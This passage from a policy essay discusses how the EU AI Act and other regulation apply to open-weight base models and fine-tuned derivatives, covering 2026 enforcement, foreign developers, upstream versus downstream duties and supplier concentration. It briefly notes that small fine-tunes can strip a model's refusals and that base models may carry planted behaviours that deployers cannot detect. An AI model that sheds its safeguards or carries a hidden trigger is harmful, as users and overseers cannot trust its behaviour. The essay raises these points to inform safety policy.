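But compute is a poor measure of lost safety. Teaching a model a lot of new material takes trillions of tokens, while fine-tuning on school mathematics was enough to weaken the refusals of Maini and colleagues' model. The one-third test would not cover a small modification that removed a powerful model's safeguards, though the broader test, a significant change in systemic risk, could in principle.

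### What changed in 2026

The one-third rule seems not to have changed over the year. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the amendments in the "Digital Omnibus", a law simplifying the AI Act, and none of them concerns people who modify models. The law firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026, but the Commission's own page dates them to 18 July 2025. The Commission's AI Office also released new answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, they cover how duties can shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

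Enforcement changed on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if those fail.

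The systemic-risk threshold may need updating. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) objects that the figure dates from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would free more base developers, and anyone who heavily modified their models, from safety duties.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products such as medical devices. A company that fine-tunes an open model to screen job applicants will therefore usually have no duties as a model provider, and none under the high-risk rules until December 2027. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

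### When the base model comes from another country

A government has the most direct power over developers on its own territory, but those developers may train few of the most widely used base models. Based on the February 2026 shares from Lambert and Brand and the earlier assumptions about uptake and retention, a safety rule for American developers would reach about 5 percent of new derivatives. The same rule would reach about 17 percent if it covered Chinese developers instead, and 1 percent if it covered only European developers.

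The EU regulates any model that enters its market, wherever the developer is based. This works well for companies with European customers or offices, but it is harder when the weights are free. The open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, so there may be nobody local to question or fine. The EU can also restrict access to a model, but that does not affect copies people already have.

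A foreign developer can avoid a model provider's duties under EU rules by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. This closes a loophole and gives companies a reason to prefer base models whose developers accept EU rules. But a small firm can't write an honest summary of training data it has never seen, so it would probably have to choose another model.

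Governments can always regulate deployers within their borders. They can require a hospital or bank to record which base model its system descends from and to test the finished system. They can also test the most popular foreign models themselves and publish the results. They don't need the developers' cooperation for this because the weights are public.

Banning foreign models is a blunter option. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it, but doesn't specify what the ban would have covered. A ban would stop law-abiding companies from using the models but would do little to stop criminals, who can keep a copy or download one elsewhere. Commey makes the related point that withholding a model delays only people who lack a substitute, such as a comparable foreign release.

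### Upstream or downstream duties?

People who favour placing safety duties on the developers of base models can point out that there are few such models and that changes made in pretraining are durable. The EU's rules for general-purpose models follow this approach. Laufer and colleagues add that rules for individual applications might burden small companies while missing the firms with the most influence over the technology.

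They also raise the main objection, that rules for base developers alone could let companies profiting from dangerous uses avoid responsibility. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every product that others will make from it, and later training can create faults that the base model never had. A costly duty may also push people toward base models from countries that don't impose one.

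The argument for downstream duties is that the risks depend on the use. A wrong answer from a medical screening tool can kill someone, while one from a grammar checker rarely matters. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow this reasoning and rely heavily on the purpose the provider states. Local courts can also reach deployers more easily, and deployers can withdraw a system that goes wrong.

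A clinic can't search trillions of tokens of pretraining data or find a planted behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. If the law held the clinic responsible for such faults, it might buy insurance or stop using AI, but it couldn't make the base model safer.

The duties of base developers and deployers cover different failures. It makes sense to require base developers to filter their data, test a few typical fine-tunes as well as the original model, and announce corrections. Deployers can test the model for their own use, watch for failures and report them. Repackagers and hubs can preserve the information that connects developers and deployers, such as licences and warnings, which often get lost along the way. Hobbyists who share an adapter with a few friends need hardly any duties.

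### Supporting several independent base models

Governments and companies could also reduce dependence on any one developer. Some already support alternatives, though mostly for economic or national reasons. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, according to Mozilla, which argues that communities should own the AI they rely on. GReverse, a technology website, reports that in 2025 South Korea chose five national developers to support: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. In the United States, Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026, and The Next Web writes that Nvidia is openly trying to catch up with China.

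The safety argument for more suppliers is that they make a very large failure less likely, but modest success in adding them might achieve less than supporters hope. If five new base models each won 5 percent of new derivatives, taken proportionally from existing suppliers, the HHI would fall from 0.51 to 0.30. The variance in the share of affected derivatives would fall by 41 percent if flaws in different base models were independent, but by only 24 percent with the correlation of 0.26 measured between model series.

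Qwen would still have 52 percent, so a flaw in all its models would affect more than half of new derivatives. The newcomers would need about 28 percent between them to bring that share down to half. Interconnects saw opportunities for rivals in particular areas, but not to overtake Qwen overall.

Cost is another objection. Many governments could afford to train a model like the Allen Institute's, but a leading general-purpose system costs far more. Spending the money on careful testing of the one model that everybody uses might do more for safety than training five mediocre ones. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about scrutiny supports that choice, especially for flaws that most base models share.

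Models also need more than different developers or countries of origin to be independent. Five national models trained on the same web pages, or on answers from the same larger model, could share many faults. A programme meant to improve safety through diversity would have to fund different data and methods, then measure whether the models' errors differed.

Public money may achieve more if spent on shared tools. Lee and colleagues found that model developers and individual volunteers do much of the work of making new models run in llama.cpp, and call for lasting public funding of such software. Better shared tools would make it easier to switch to any new base model, including one released because the leading model had a serious flaw.
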